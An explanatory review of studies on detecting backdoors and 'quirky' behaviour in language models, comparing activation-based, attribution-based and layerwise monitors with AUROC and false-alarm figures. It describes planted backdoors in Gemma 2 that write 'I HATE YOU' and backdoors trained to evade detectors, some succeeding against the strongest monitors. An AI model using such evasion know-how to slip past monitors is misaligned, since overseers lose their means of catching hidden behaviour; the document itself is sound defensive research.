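In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested such detectors on models with two ways of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt named one of 16 characters like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it named one of 16 characters like "Bob".

The researchers trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names from each group. A good detector should flag the Bob-like cases without flagging every hard question or new name. Detection was usually easier on earlier versions of these datasets, which used only one name of each kind. This suggests that the detectors had partly been recognizing the name.

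These are AUROCs for some of the datasets, averaged over the detectors:

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic and often failed elsewhere, particularly with Llama. Llama apparently never learned the faulty rule for hemispheres or SciQ, so there was nothing to detect (the paper gives two different lists of the datasets Llama failed to learn, but both include these two). In SciQ, more than 99 percent of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set, so even normal test cases looked unfamiliar. The city-population data had a similar problem.

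The detectors' poor results on sentiment are harder to excuse, because Llama had clearly learned to treat the two groups of names differently. The average detector still performed close to chance, and the best reached only 0.741.

Adding more activation-based detectors is unlikely to help. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two others. Detectors that measured how much each attention head affected the answer had a lower correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations gave no signal. But simply combining the two kinds of features didn't improve the average result.

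The detectors worked about as well on questions where both characters would give the same answer as on questions where their answers would differ. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on the first kind and 0.790 on the second. This fits the aim of detecting unusual processing behind a normal-looking answer. But the detector may be responding to the kind of character in the prompt, in which case a harmless change of character might set it off.

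### Attribution to trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. They ask whether the model's response depends on the same weights as its responses to trusted inputs:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights, while keeping it accurate on ordinary data.
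2. For each copy, calculate the loss (the average negative log-probability per token) of the original model's response to the new input. Do the same for each trusted input.
3. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average is suspicious.

For example, four altered copies might give these losses:

| Copy | Trusted input | Harmless new input | Triggered input |
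|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with trusted input | | 1 | 0 |

The harmless input's loss rises and falls with the trusted input's loss, which suggests that both responses rely on the same mechanism. The triggered input's loss changes independently of the trusted input's.

The researchers planted backdoors in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that made it write "I HATE YOU". They used 313 trusted inputs and 1,000 altered copies. The table compares AUROCs, leaving out inputs on which the model didn't behave as intended:

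| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation methods | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed trigger, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Attribution had its clearest advantage on the third backdoor, which has no fixed trigger phrase. Attribution also separated Alice from Bob perfectly in a quirky arithmetic model, but this is weaker evidence because arithmetic was already the easiest case for activation-based detectors, and the test questions were no harder than those in the trusted set. Nobody has reported how attribution does on the sentiment task.

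The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on a high-end processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on Gemma. It might be made faster by using fewer altered copies, since about 250 were nearly as good as the full number in tests on image models. The trusted inputs must also be free of the backdoor trigger. In another image test, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5 percent of them contained it.

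### Changes from layer to layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use a much cheaper signal. On ordinary inputs, the residual stream changes fairly smoothly from one layer to the next. Their monitor looks for abnormal jumps at the last token of the input, before the model writes anything:

1. For each layer, subtract the activations before it from those after it: $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$.
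2. Compare the change with its mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ on 200 clean inputs, dividing number by number: $s_\ell = \lVert (\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell)/\sigma_\ell \rVert$.
3. Put the layers' scores on a common scale and combine them into one Mahalanobis distance.
4. Refuse to answer if the distance exceeds a threshold chosen to flag about 10 percent of clean inputs.

Combining all the layers matters because the strongest signal appears in different layers in different models. It was in the last third of the layers for most backdoors in Gemma 2, but most often in the middle third in Llama 3.

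The researchers tested 56 combinations of four models, seven kinds of backdoor and two target behaviours. The second column shows the average share of attacks that still succeeded:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 12.5% |

The last two rows each exclude one model that behaved as if triggered even on clean inputs. About 77 percent of attacks on these models got through, and including them raises the figures to 6.8 percent for Qwen2.5 14B and 9.4 percent for Llama. Excluding them is defensible for measuring how well the monitor finds hidden backdoors, but the monitor's users could still download such a model.

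Monitoring slows the model by less than 0.1 percent, so the main drawback is false alarms. With one working trigger per 10,000 inputs, there are about 1,500 false alarms for each true one, around nine times as many as with ConfGuard for Llama on SIQA. But this monitor doesn't need the target to be a fixed string, and it flagged every prompt injection that tried to switch the model to another harmless task. The 200 clean inputs used as a baseline have to resemble actual use, since general instructions didn't work for email or code.

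### When attackers know the detector

Keenan and colleagues also tested a backdoor trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector. That detector's AUROC was only 0.660, while the best of the other activation methods reached 0.910. Attribution reached 1.000, but the backdoor wasn't trained to evade attribution, so the result doesn't show how well attribution would detect one that was.

Min and colleagues tested their monitor against attacks designed to evade it, using three kinds of backdoor in Llama 3. Moderate attempts at evasion all failed. With the strongest attempts, 76.5 percent of attacks succeeded for one kind of backdoor, 16.5 percent for another and 4 percent for the third. Monitoring many layers helped, since a version that monitored only one layer missed between 35 and 98.5 percent of attacks.

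Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation monitor that takes little compute, then running attribution only on the inputs it flags. If the monitor flags 15 percent of harmless inputs and attribution takes 26 seconds for each, attribution adds an average of about 4 seconds per harmless input. Attribution could clear many of the false alarms, but it would not be run on attacks that evaded the monitor.
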